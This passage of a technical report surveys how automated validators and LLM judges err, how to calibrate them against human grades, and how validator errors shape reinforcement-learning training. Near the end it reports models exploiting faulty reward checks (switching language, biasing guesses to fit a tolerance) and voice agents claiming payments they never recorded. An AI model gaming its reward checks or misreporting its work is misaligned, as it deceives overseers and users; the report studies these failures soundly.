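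If three checks of this quality were independent, their majority vote would be right 89.6% of the time. The majority vote of these three is right only 81.5% of the time, hardly better than one check alone, because two of them favour longer answers. A padded answer that misses the question therefore passes by two votes to one.

A statistical model that assumes independence makes this worse. The first check agrees with each length check on 68% of answers, and putting these figures into the equations above gives the following estimates:

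| Check | True accuracy | Estimated from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses the question | 80% | 69% |
| Word count | 80% | 97% |
| Sentence count | 80% | 97% |

Because the two length checks almost always agree, the model estimates that both are nearly always right and gives the least weight to the only independent check. PAJAMA discards programs whose text is too similar, but a word counter and a sentence counter can both pass this filter because their code can look quite different.

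Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model the shared causes directly. They assume that each judge's score depends on the true quality of the response and also on hidden *confounders*, such as length or style, that affect several judges at once. From the scores they calculate a table that shows how closely each pair of judges is related once all the other judges are taken into account (the precision matrix, Θ). They then split it into two parts:

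Θ = *S* − *L*.

*S* represents direct links between particular judges and is sparse, meaning most of its entries are zero. A few hidden causes can explain *L*. One version of the method treats the strongest cause in *L* as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they reflect it. A second version, for yes-or-no judgements, sorts the judges into three groups that are independent once quality and the confounder are fixed. It then solves for the hidden causes much as the three-check calculation solves for accuracy.

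The method's weak point is deciding which hidden cause is quality. Zhao and colleagues assume that quality produces the strongest variation that all the judges share. If most of the judges reward length, the strongest shared cause may be length, and the method would then rate answers by length. Agreement among the judges can reveal that two causes are at work, but identifying which one is quality takes outside evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when the assumption is doubtful.

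Tests of the method mainly used 11 to 20 language models as judges. The method had the lowest error on all six datasets with numerical ratings. Its largest reduction in error was 26.8% relative to a majority vote, but on that dataset its error was only about 8% lower than that of the best alternative. One of its two versions was the most accurate on five of six datasets of classifications and preferences. The other version was sometimes less accurate than a majority vote (54.3% against 62.6% in one case), so a developer who picks the wrong version can lose accuracy.

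In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote 30 programs, and Zhao and colleagues added them one at a time, each time choosing the one that most reduced the error on labelled examples. The method did best with eight programs added, when its error was 15.2% lower than that of a majority vote. This shows that the method combined the mixture better than voting did, but not how much the programs contributed.

### Corrections that didn't carry over

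*AutoPyVerifier* uses labelled errors to correct its checks and reports large gains. Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* and found almost no benefit on new material.

Their system, ExecJudges, grades how relevant a passage is to a search query. For each query, Claude Opus 5.5 writes three programs of about 70 lines from the same prompt. Each program answers fixed questions about every passage, such as whether it contains an exact answer, and a fixed formula turns the answers into a grade. The final grade is the average of the three, rounded down. Trained human assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, provided the labels. Agichtein and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but treats a large difference in grade as worse than a small one.

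Labels helped substantially when the model was given them before it wrote the programs. With 16 graded passages per query in the prompt, alpha rose from 0.61 to 0.76, from 0.48 to 0.65 and from 0.65 to 0.75 on the three collections. More than half of the gain came from the first four labels, one for each grade. Agichtein and colleagues left the labelled passages out of the evaluation, so the gain did not come from programs that reproduced the labels in the prompt.

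Agichtein and colleagues showed the model the errors its finished programs had made on the 16 labelled passages and asked it to revise the programs. The error rate on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%, but on all other passages alpha changed by only +0.002, −0.005 and +0.006 in the three collections. They also tried revising the code that the programs share, revising the instructions to the model, and having it write guidelines from labelled queries. None of these raised agreement on passages that were not used for the correction, and the guidelines lowered it.

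The most important difference between the two studies is that only ExecJudges tested its results on new examples. If it had used only the labelled passages, its corrections would have looked excellent, since they removed about two thirds of the errors there. *AutoPyVerifier* has no comparable test, so part of its gain may be limited to the labelled examples.

Overfitting is probably only part of the explanation, because the starting points were so different. Many of the first sets of checks in *AutoPyVerifier* rejected nearly everything. A handful of labelled errors is enough to expose such a fault, and repairing it should help on new outputs too. The ExecJudges programs were already reasonable, and the model had seen the 16 labels while writing them. Their remaining errors were more likely to be specific to one passage, so a rule that fixes one of them may not fix any others. *AutoPyVerifier*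 also had more labels to work with, 60 to 300 for one set of checks compared with 16 for each query in ExecJudges.

Sixteen labels are too few to reliably distinguish good programs from very good ones. A program that is right on 90% of all passages has a 19% chance of getting all 16 right, and one that is right on 98% has a 72% chance. Once a program gets every labelled passage right, the labels provide no further guidance.

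Labels also don't seem to make up for using a less capable model to write the programs. When Agichtein and colleagues used the open model GPT-OSS-120B, it scored lower with 16 labels per query than Claude Opus 5.5 did with none. This is consistent with the failure of Claude Haiku 4.5 on LiveCodeBench.

### Why three programs were enough

Adding programs to ExecJudges stopped helping after about three. Going from one program to three raised alpha by 0.016 to 0.031, mostly because of the second program. Beyond three, the gain was smaller than the difference between two attempts at writing the same program. PAJAMA kept improving up to about 20 programs.

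This is probably because PAJAMA's programs address ten different criteria, while all the ExecJudges programs for a query come from one prompt. By the formula for the effective number of criteria in a rubric, three programs whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 1.5 independent programs. Adding more programs with the same correlation never raises that number above two.

One query asked what cold bridging is. All of the programs looked for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge". One passage explained the idea as heat and cold travelling across "anything in your wall that's not insulation". It contained none of those phrases, so the programs graded it 0, although the human assessor had given it a 2. More programs from the same prompt would probably have looked for the same phrases, and no statistical model could have discovered the error from the programs' votes,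 because they all agreed.

This also limits how useful disagreement is as a warning. It worked in PAJAMA, where sending the pairs with the most divided votes to a language model gave better results than sending random ones. But in ExecJudges, the programs were no more likely to do badly on the queries where they disagreed most. A developer who checks only the disputed outputs will miss the errors that the programs share.

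### Choosing the labelled outputs

Which outputs are labelled can matter more than how many. The 16 passages in the main ExecJudges experiment covered every grade evenly, which is possible only if someone has already graded them. When Agichtein and colleagues instead labelled the three passages that a standard keyword search ranked highest, as an assessor could do in practice, the benefit nearly disappeared.

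An unrepresentative sample of labels can make a model's programs worse than having no labels. In one test, the model saw 64 labels per query, of which only about five marked relevant passages, but half of the passages it had to judge were relevant. Its programs became too strict and agreed with the assessors less (0.33 to 0.38) than programs written without labels (0.50). Telling the model that relevant passages were under-represented restored part of the lost agreement. The same could easily happen with a validator for hard tasks, where a random sample of attempts contains few correct ones.

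Some labels also have to stay out of the search. A developer with 300 labelled outputs might show the model 50, use 150 to choose among versions and keep 100 for a single test at the end. The developer should split the outputs by task, keeping all answers to the same task in the same group. Otherwise, a check that has merely adapted to the wording of a task will pass the final test.

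## Calibrating verdicts against human raters

Most of the methods described so far treat labels as fixed facts. Setting some aside for a final test still leaves open who should supply the labels and how far to trust them. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) is an early account of what happens when a person has to produce the labels while a model writes the checks.

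### EvalGen

Their tool, EvalGen, serves the same users as SPADE, which Shankar also led: developers who run one prompt on many inputs. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes criteria in ordinary words, such as a length limit. The developer edits the list and decides whether code or a language model should test each criterion.
2. GPT-4 writes several candidate implementations of each criterion, and EvalGen runs them on all the outputs.
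3. In the meantime, the developer grades outputs one at a time with a thumbs up or a thumbs down.
4. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the implementation that best matches the grades, provided that it doesn't fail too many good outputs.
5. A report card shows how well the chosen set agrees with the grades.

Coverage and the false failure rate (FFR) have the same meaning as in SPADE. Coverage is the share of bad outputs that at least one check fails, and FFR is the share of good outputs that at least one check fails. EvalGen combines them into a single measure:

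Alignment = 2 × Coverage × (1 − FFR) / (Coverage + 1 − FFR).

A set that passes everything or fails everything has an alignment of 0. A coin toss has an alignment of 50%, because it fails half of the bad outputs and half of the good ones.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE on two prompts, one for extracting information from 84 doctor-patient conversations and the other for writing descriptions of 100 products. Two of the researchers graded every output. SPADE received all the grades, while EvalGen received only 16 per prompt, but a person chose its criteria.

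| Prompt and tool | Checks | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 3 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Medical, SPADE | 5 | 33% | 10% | 48% |
| Product, EvalGen | 4 | 73% | 39% | 66% |
| Product, SPADE | 9 | 49% | 39% | 54% |

On the product prompt, EvalGen caught more of the bad outputs than the other tool with fewer than half as many checks, so having a person choose the criteria seems to have helped more than the extra grades. Neither tool produced a set of checks that a developer could rely on. The medical checks let through two thirds of the bad outputs, and the product checks failed two fifths of the good ones. The medical result also shows a weakness in the alignment measure, because the checks scored below a coin toss even though they failed bad outputs three times as often as good ones.

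### Criteria that change during grading

Nine practitioners who had built products with language models then tried EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. They worked on a prompt for picking out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describing each in a sentence.

Five of the nine participants changed their criteria as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. They added criteria when they met new kinds of faults and reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to pass those with mostly proper nouns. One of these two also mentioned twice having failed an output only to stay consistent with earlier grades, not because it seemed bad.

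Sometimes the code matched one person's reading of a criterion but not another's. All the participants had a criterion against hashtags. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike", while another accepted "Nike" without the hash sign. Both received the same function, which looked for a hash sign in the output. It agreed with the second person's grades but not the first's. Grading more outputs could not have helped the first person, because every candidate function used the same reading of the criterion.

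When a grader's criteria drift, a fixed set of labels goes out of date. Suppose the person who graded the hundred outputs in the opening example relaxes one criterion and now passes six more outputs, all of which the validator fails. The share of correct outputs that the validator accepts drops from 45 of 60 (75%) to 45 of 66 (68%), even though its code hasn't changed. If a developer had tuned the validator to the old labels, it would now reflect a standard the grader no longer holds.

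A grader's later standard isn't always better than the earlier one. The grader may have noticed a real ambiguity, or may just have got used to the model's faults. For a validator, the task statement offers some protection, because the grader can check whether its wording supports the new standard. If it doesn't, a developer who adopts that standard also has to reword the task, or the validator will enforce a rule that no candidate has seen.

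A study of nine people in 40-minute sessions can show that drift happens, but not how long it lasts or how many verdicts it changes. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, looked for drift in a different setting. Ten experts (dietitians and mathematics teachers) and ten lay users wrote criteria for three prompts each, first from the prompt alone and then after reading three outputs. Both groups added criteria at the second stage. Some additions corrected errors, as when a dietitian ruled out a particular diet after seeing a model recommend it. Others described whatever the outputs happened to contain, such as bulleted lists, and here the criteria from experts, lay users and five language models began to converge. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether the change is drift or overfitting to the outputs. Their study can't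 settle the question because it collected criteria rather than verdicts, but its findings are a good reason to write criteria down before reading any outputs and to record every later change.

A more direct test is to have people grade the same thing twice. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, with one idea repeated unchanged. The two ratings of that idea had a reliability of 0.59, where 1 would mean identical scores. Its average rating rose by 0.44 points on a ten-point scale, but the 95% interval (−0.12 to 1.01) includes zero, so the study gives stronger evidence that individuals rate inconsistently than that their ratings drift in a shared direction.

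Between the rounds, the researchers adjusted a model's selection of ideas to match the first ratings. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but this gain disappeared once they subtracted the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. The adjusted difference is uncertain (−0.77 to 0.45), so a modest real gain remains possible. Rating a research idea is also far more subjective than deciding whether an agent refunded the right ticket. Still, repeating a few items is an easy precaution when grading takes more than a day or two.

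### Drawing and grading a sample

A calibration that takes these problems into account could run like this:

1. Freeze the validator, and write down the rule for grading.
2. Draw a sample that contains both passes and failures, and record the share taken from each group.
3. Have at least two people grade every output. They should see neither the validator's verdict nor each other's grades.
4. Measure how well the graders agree with each other, then settle their disagreements. If this changes the rule, regrade the whole sample.
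5. Estimate the validator's two error rates, with intervals.
6. Correct the reported pass rate, or repair the validator and test it on a new sample.

Grades used to choose or repair checks can't be reused in step 5, for the reasons that apply to any fitted set of checks. The two tasks also need different samples. To choose among implementations, EvalGen alternates between outputs that are likely bad and outputs that are likely good, based on its candidate checks. With 16 grades, this gave more consistent results over ten trials than random sampling did. But a sample that depends on the checks' own verdicts gives misleading error rates unless the developer weights it.

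Consider the harder tasks from the opening example, where 100 of 1,000 outputs are correct and the validator passes 165. A developer grades 100 of the passes and 100 of the failures:

| Validator's verdict | Graded | Found correct | Outputs with this verdict | Estimated correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100 | 45 | 165 | 74 |
| Fail | 100 | 3 | 835 | 25 |

In the sample, the validator accepted 45 of the 48 correct outputs, or 94%. That figure is far too high because the sample includes most of the outputs the validator accepted and few of those it rejected. Scaling each row up to its full size gives a corrected rate of 75%, or 74 of 99.

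Human grading errors matter most when correct work is rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are correct, and a person grades them all with a 5% error rate. The person passes 95 of the correct outputs and 45 of the 900 wrong ones. A perfect validator would accept only 95 of those 140 outputs, so judged against the person's grades, it would appear to accept 68% of correct work. A second grader would catch many of these errors if the two don't make the same ones.

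Labels that come from tests need checking too. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), a study of how models review software patches, took 90 labels from two sets of tests and later checked each one against seven written rules. Eleven labels changed. Eight correct patches had been labeled wrong, mostly because a test required a detail of the official fix that the bug report never mentioned, such as the name of a helper function. The other three patches had been labeled correct but failed on an input that no test covered.

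### Intervals for the two error rates

In the hundred-output example, the validator accepts 45 of 60 correct outputs. With a different 60, it might have accepted 40 or 50. A standard way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval. For an observed share p̂ in a sample of *n*, it is

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n),

with *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 45 of 60 it runs from 0.63 to 0.84. For the 36 of 40 wrong outputs that the validator rejects, it runs from 0.77 to 0.96. The false rejection rate could therefore be anything from 16% to 37%, and the false acceptance rate anything from 4% to 23%.

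Rare errors in a large group are the hardest to estimate. Finding 3 correct outputs among 100 graded failures gives an interval of 1.0% to 8.5% for the share of failures that are actually correct. Across all 835 failures, that is between 9 and 71 correct outputs that the validator rejected. The share of correct outputs it accepts could therefore be anywhere from 51% to 90%, even if the count of correct passes were exact. Narrowing that range requires grading more failures rather than more passes.

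These intervals are valid only if the outputs are independent, which is rarely true when a model writes a separate validator for each task. In VerifierBench, about nine in ten false rejections came from validators that rejected every candidate for their task. Suppose the 60 correct outputs come from 12 tasks, five from each, and verdicts within a task have a correlation of 0.8. The usual formula for clustered samples makes them equivalent to 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 14, independent outputs. The interval for the acceptance rate widens from 63–84% to roughly 49–90%. A developer with a fixed budget should therefore grade a few attempts on many tasks instead of many attempts on a few.

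### Correcting a reported pass rate

Once the error rates are known, simple algebra removes their effect on the average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set this out for language models that act as judges, but the method needs only pass/fail verdicts and works equally well for code. Let θ be the true share of correct outputs, *q*₁ the share of correct work that the validator accepts, and *q*₀ the share of wrong work that it rejects. The validator's passes are a mixture of correct work it accepted and wrong work it failed to reject, so the expected pass rate is

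p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives the correction, which dates from a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

In the example, p is 0.49, q₁ is 0.75 and q₀ is 0.90, so that

θ = (0.49 − 0.10) / (0.75 − 0.10) = 0.60.

The formula necessarily recovers the true rate here, because the error rates come from the same hundred outputs. It becomes useful when the validator judges, say, 10,000 new outputs that nobody has graded.

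The equation also shows that, with these error rates, an uncorrected score is too high when the true rate is below 29% and too low when the true rate is above it, so the same validator can overrate a weak model and underrate a strong one.

The corrected score inherits the uncertainty of the calibration. If *n* is the number of outputs the validator judged, and *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the numbers of correct and wrong outputs that people graded, its variance is approximately

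Var(θ) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Running the validator on more outputs shrinks only the first term. Suppose it passes 49% of the 10,000 new outputs and the calibration set is still the original hundred outputs. With the small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend, the 95% interval for the true rate is 48% to 72%. Nearly all of that width comes from having only a hundred human grades.

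It may seem better to ignore the validator and use the grades alone. If the hundred outputs are a random sample of the kind of work being scored, there are three options:

| Use of the 100 human grades | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Report the share that people passed | 60% | 50–69% |
| Correct the validator's pass rate with the formula | 60% | 48–72% |
| Weight the grades by the validator's verdicts | 60% | 53–67% |

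The third method calculates the share of correct outputs among the graded passes (45 of 49) and among the graded failures (15 of 51), then applies these shares to the validator's passes and failures on the new outputs. It has the narrowest interval because it uses both the hand grades and the validator's verdicts on the new outputs. The correction formula does worse than hand grading alone.

Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which the formula beats hand grading, assuming that the validator's verdicts are free. A validator that is equally accurate on correct and wrong work must be right at least 85% of the time to meet it. At 90% accuracy, the formula does better only when the true pass rate is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven language-model judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of responses, met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini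 did on an easier benchmark. The best validators in VerifierBench, which accepted 67% of correct work and rejected 95% of wrong work, would not meet it at any pass rate. For a single measurement, then, it would be better to have the human raters grade the outputs directly. Calibration is worthwhile when one set of error rates can be reused for many later runs.

The best way to divide grading between correct and wrong outputs depends on the pass rate. When few outputs pass, most of the grades should go to wrong outputs, because a small change in the false acceptance rate then changes the result a lot. Lee and colleagues suggest grading about ten correct and ten wrong outputs first, then using the rough error rates to plan the rest. This is difficult in practice because nobody knows which outputs are correct until someone has graded them.

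### When the correction fails

The formula assumes that the validator's two error rates are the same on the new outputs as on the graded ones. Its main advantage over the alternatives is that the share of correct outputs can differ between the two sets. Suppose the 10,000 new outputs come from harder tasks, only 10% of them are correct, and the validator passes 16.5%. The formula gives (0.165 − 0.10) / 0.65 = 10%, which is right. Weighting the old grades by verdict gives 40%, because it assumes that a pass is as likely to be right as it was on the easier tasks. Another common method adds the average error found in calibration (11 points) to the new pass rate and gives 27.5%.

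But harder tasks can easily change the error rates too. Wrong attempts may look more plausible, and correct ones may take forms that the validator's author never considered. If the false acceptance rate rose from 10% to 20% in this example, the validator would pass 25.5% of the outputs, and the formula would give 24%, more than twice the true figure. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate rates for groups that may differ, such as short and long responses. For validation code, an obvious choice is to group outputs by the kind of task.

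An impossible result is one sign that the assumed error rates no longer hold. If the validator passes 8% of outputs and the assumed false acceptance rate is 10%, the formula gives a negative share of correct work. Chance can cause this when the true share is near zero, but it does not explain a clearly negative value. The formula also cannot be used for a validator that rejects every output, because *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1 is then zero.

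A validator can rank two models in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. If the rates are the same, it shrinks the gap between the models' scores but keeps their order. Suppose that model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%, and that the validator accepts 75% of A's correct work but 90% of B's, perhaps because B formats its answers in the way the checks expect. With a false acceptance rate of 10% for both, A passes 49% of the time and B 54%. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates would leave them in the wrong order. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends that anyone who shares a calibration set between models justify doing so and report both error rates with their intervals.

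### An audit of failed computer-use attempts

In July 2026, Dong, Ma and colleagues (a different group from the developers of AutoIF) published *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, an audit that follows several of these steps. They examined 150 public attempts by agents that operate a browser or desktop, all of which a benchmark's script had marked as failures. They don't say whether people or models wrote the scripts.

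Two language models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, read the records of all 150 attempts, including the screenshots. Two groups of people then graded 104 of the attempts without seeing the models' answers or each other's. These were the 74 attempts on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, plus 30 on which they agreed. A majority vote settled the cases where the two groups differed. The labels on the other 46 attempts come from the models alone.

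| Benchmark | Failures audited | Correct attempts | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 |

The scripts wrongly failed 16 correct attempts, and another 7 agents were given tasks that could not be completed. These 23 cases make up 15.3% of the failures, with an interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. In one case, the script's answer comparison rejected an agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. One of the broken tasks asked for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The figures for individual benchmarks are very rough. WorkArena had no errors in 24 attempts, but its true error rate could still be as high as 14%.

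The two human groups gave the same verdict on 85.6% of the 104 shared attempts, with a kappa of 0.59. One group judged 20.2% of the failures to be undeserved, and the other 13.5%. Agreement between people and models was much lower, with a kappa of 0.19 to 0.32. The set was unusually hard to judge because the researchers included every attempt that had divided the models, so agreement on ordinary attempts would probably be higher. Still, the choice of human group changed the estimate by nearly seven points, which is more than the distance from 15.3% to either end of its interval.

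The graders also found fewer wrongly failed attempts when Dong and colleagues withheld the screenshots. GPT-5.5 found 8 instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. A grader that sees only the log will tend to confirm the script's verdict.

The scripts' false rejection rate is the share of correct attempts that they fail, which differs from the 10.7% of failed attempts that were correct. Suppose that every attempt a script passes is correct. If it fails 600 of 1,000 attempts and 10.7% of those failures, or 64, were correct, it has rejected 64 of 464 correct attempts, or 14%. If a weaker agent fails 900 times, the same 10.7% means that the script has rejected 96 of 196 correct attempts, or 49%.

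An audit of failures also cannot reveal false acceptances, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge. In the example with 400 passes, the true success rate is 46.4% if every pass is deserved. If 64 of the passes are undeserved, the true rate is exactly the 40% that the benchmark reported. Reading only failures can therefore make a benchmark seem to understate success when its false rejections and false acceptances cancel out.

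*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two studies that found errors among software patches that passed the tests on versions of SWE-bench. One manually analyzed 251 patches by an agent running GPT-4 and found that 12.75% were wrong but had passed. The other covered three systems and found that an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong. Reviewing only passes, however, can't find correct work that the tests rejected.

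### Agreement between code and a model

Human grading is expensive, so a developer may compare two automatic validators instead. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) did this in *VAmoS Part Deux* for a benchmark of voice agents that answer calls about utility bills. One validator was code that searched the transcript for the required figures and phrases. The other was a language model that received the same checks and the same extracts from the call.

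The code and the better of two models agreed on 99.1% of 744 checks from 97 calls. The researchers reviewed the cases where either model disagreed with the code, and found the model right in 7 and the code right in 8. The code's mistakes all came from parsing speech, such as mistaking a postal code for an amount of money, while the models overlooked evidence or contradicted themselves.

These reviews show how the two kinds of validator differ, but not how often either is wrong, because nobody graded the checks on which they agreed. If both had been wrong on 50 checks because of a gap in the record, the agreement would still have been 99.1%. Meyer and colleagues say that the figure measures consistency between two fallible methods, not accuracy.

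In the main experiment, where the model did the grading, the researchers audited 228 calls against the databases and other records and confirmed 60 wrong verdicts. Some came from tool results that were missing from the record or listed in the wrong order, and a code validator reading the same record could have shared these errors. The researchers chose many of the calls because they suspected an error, so 60 in 228 isn't an estimate of the error rate.

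Labels are also unreliable when the rater sees too little. The simulated callers could hear the agent but could not see what it did. They declared their goal met on 2,072 calls, and the model validator failed 1,122 of these. An agent could say it had recorded a payment when it had not, and the caller had no way to tell.

A modest number of human labels would have been better evidence of accuracy than the 744 comparisons are. If people with access to the databases graded a random 100 of the agreed checks and found no errors, the confidence interval for the shared error rate would run from zero to about 4%.

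## What validator errors do in training

Validator errors in training change the model itself, rather than just its score on a benchmark. How much harm they do depends on how the training algorithm turns verdicts into updates and on whether the same error recurs.

### From verdicts to a learning signal

Most recent experiments use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at one task, often 8 or 16, and the validator gives each attempt *i* a reward *r_i*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The algorithm then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

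A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r).

The result, A_i, is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely. If two attempts out of eight pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each pass gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If one of the six failures was a correct attempt that the validator wrongly rejected, it also gets −0.58, and the model becomes less likely to repeat it.

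If all eight attempts get the same verdict, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

### How random errors scale the signal

Suppose that the validator errs at random, with a false acceptance rate *a* and a false rejection rate *b*. A correct attempt earns an average reward of 1 − *b*, and a wrong one earns *a*. If *c* is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, the expected reward is

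E[r] = a + (1 − a − b) c.

Every attempt in the group receives the constant *a*, so subtracting the group's average removes it. With c̄ for the share of correct attempts, what remains is

E[r] − mean = (1 − a − b)(c − c̄) = J (c − c̄), where J = 1 − a − b.

A perfect validator would give *c* − c̄, so random errors multiply the signal by J. In the hundred-output example from the start of this report, *a* is 0.10 and *b* is 0.25, so J is 0.65. (The same number appears in the denominator of the formula for correcting a pass rate.)

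Dividing by the standard deviation also makes the same validator weaken the signal more on hard tasks. In a large group with 60% correct attempts, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong attempts falls from 2.04 under a perfect validator to 1.30 under this one, a ratio of 0.64. If only 10% of attempts are correct, the gap falls from 3.33 to 1.75, a ratio of 0.53.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives how validator errors should affect training over many updates. If J is above zero, the share of wrong attempts shrinks towards zero, but more slowly than with a perfect validator. If J is zero, the verdicts carry no information and the model drifts. If J is below zero, the validator is more likely to pass a wrong attempt than a correct one, and training makes the model worse.

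To test how validator errors affect training, researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and deliberately flipped some of the verdicts. Each figure is an average of five runs. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems.

| J | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
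| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The claim that noise only slows learning has less support than the reversal below zero. Every run stopped after 1,410 steps, so it is unknown whether the noisy ones would have caught up. Many developers also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Under the same theory, training with this penalty settles at an accuracy that depends on J, and further steps don't close the gap.

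The two rows with J = 0.3 suggest that false acceptances harm training more than false rejections do. The standard deviation may explain why. When 13% of attempts are correct, a validator with only false rejections passes about 4% of attempts, so each rare pass gets a large advantage. A validator with only false acceptances passes 74%, most of them wrong. Groups of eight reduce the difference, because about three in four groups would contain no pass under the first validator.

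### A grid of error rates

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a larger model, Qwen3 8B, on 374 short Python problems from MBPP, a dataset in which people wrote the problems and three tests for each. The reward was the share of tests passed. They varied the two error rates separately and recorded the best validation reward that each run reached. The model scored 0.487 before training and 0.900 after training with correct verdicts. Part of the grid looks like this:

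| False rejection rate | False acceptance 5% | False acceptance 30% | False acceptance 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.892 | 0.905 | 0.878 |
| 30% | 0.900 | 0.869 | 0.864 |
| 50% | 0.896 | 0.888 | 0.781 |

The model still improved a great deal in the corner with both rates at 50%, where J is zero. This seems to contradict the theory, but the noise did not affect a fixed penalty for responses without a code block, so the model could still learn to include one. The figure is also a peak from a single random seed, the same one used for every setting in the grid. In a separate experiment, with four seeds and a different way of flipping half the verdicts, the peak averaged only 0.60.

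The paper originally advised developers to put precision first, which means avoiding false acceptances even at the cost of more false rejections. The revised version no longer draws that conclusion, because the design of the grid can't show which error matters more. For each group of attempts, the program made two random decisions, one for each type of error, and applied them to the whole group. If only one error occurred, all the attempts got the same reward and the group taught nothing. If both occurred, every verdict was inverted. Leaving the format penalty aside, the advantages were therefore

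- unchanged with probability (1 − a)(1 − b),
- reversed with probability ab,
- zero otherwise.

Their expected value is J times the true advantage, as derived above, and swapping *a* and *b* doesn't change it. Any difference between two mirrored cells of the grid is therefore essentially chance. The largest such difference is 2.6 points, between 0.860 and 0.886, which shows how much chance can affect any single cell.

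The way in which errors cluster had a clearer effect. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the verdicts of whole groups 10% of the time, the peak was 0.891. When they inverted 10% of attempts independently, it fell to 0.864, and inverting individual test results gave 0.854. An inverted group teaches the wrong lesson once, but other groups outvote it. Independent errors disturb the ranking inside many more groups. (These comparisons rest on two to six seeds.)

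### Where the studies agree

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) compared 58 studies of errors in training rewards and found broad agreement that random errors mostly slow learning, and that the kind of error matters more than the rate. In one study of mathematics problems, flipping the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final score only from 75.9% to 72.0%.

However, a Llama model in the same study collapsed at a 30% flip rate, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on validators for agents.

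### Errors that repeat

A program that wrongly rejects one correct attempt will usually reject similar attempts too, so its errors are not well described as random.

An average J does not show how errors are distributed across tasks. For GPT-6-astra's validators in VerifierBench, it is 0.67 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.62. If the errors were random, a model trained on these verdicts would learn from every task at a reduced rate. But Yin and colleagues found that most of GPT-6-astra's validators accepted either every correct candidate for their task or none. The trained model would learn almost normally from tasks whose validators accepted every correct candidate, and would learn nothing useful from tasks whose validators accepted none, however long it trained. If most tasks of one kind had validators that accepted none, the model would not acquire the skill those tasks were meant to teach.

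Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested the effects of repeated validator errors by training two small models to add and subtract decimals. This task has a perfect validator, into which they introduced one fault at a time. Random errors delayed learning, as expected. Repeated errors had very different effects depending on whether the validator accepted wrong answers or rejected correct ones.

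**False rejections.** A model can still learn despite repeated false rejections if it can find a form of correct answer that the validator accepts. In the most extreme case, the validator rejected every answer written in English. Nearly all the early answers were in English, so J started close to zero and the theory would predict almost no progress. But Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then to do the arithmetic. The other model, OLMo, got past the language test in a different way.

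One faulty validator wrongly accepted any answer within a fixed percentage of the right one. By about training step 50, nearly every wrong answer fell within that margin, so nearly every attempt passed and learning stalled. A version that accepted errors on only one side of the right answer made fewer mistakes at the start but led to worse final results, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

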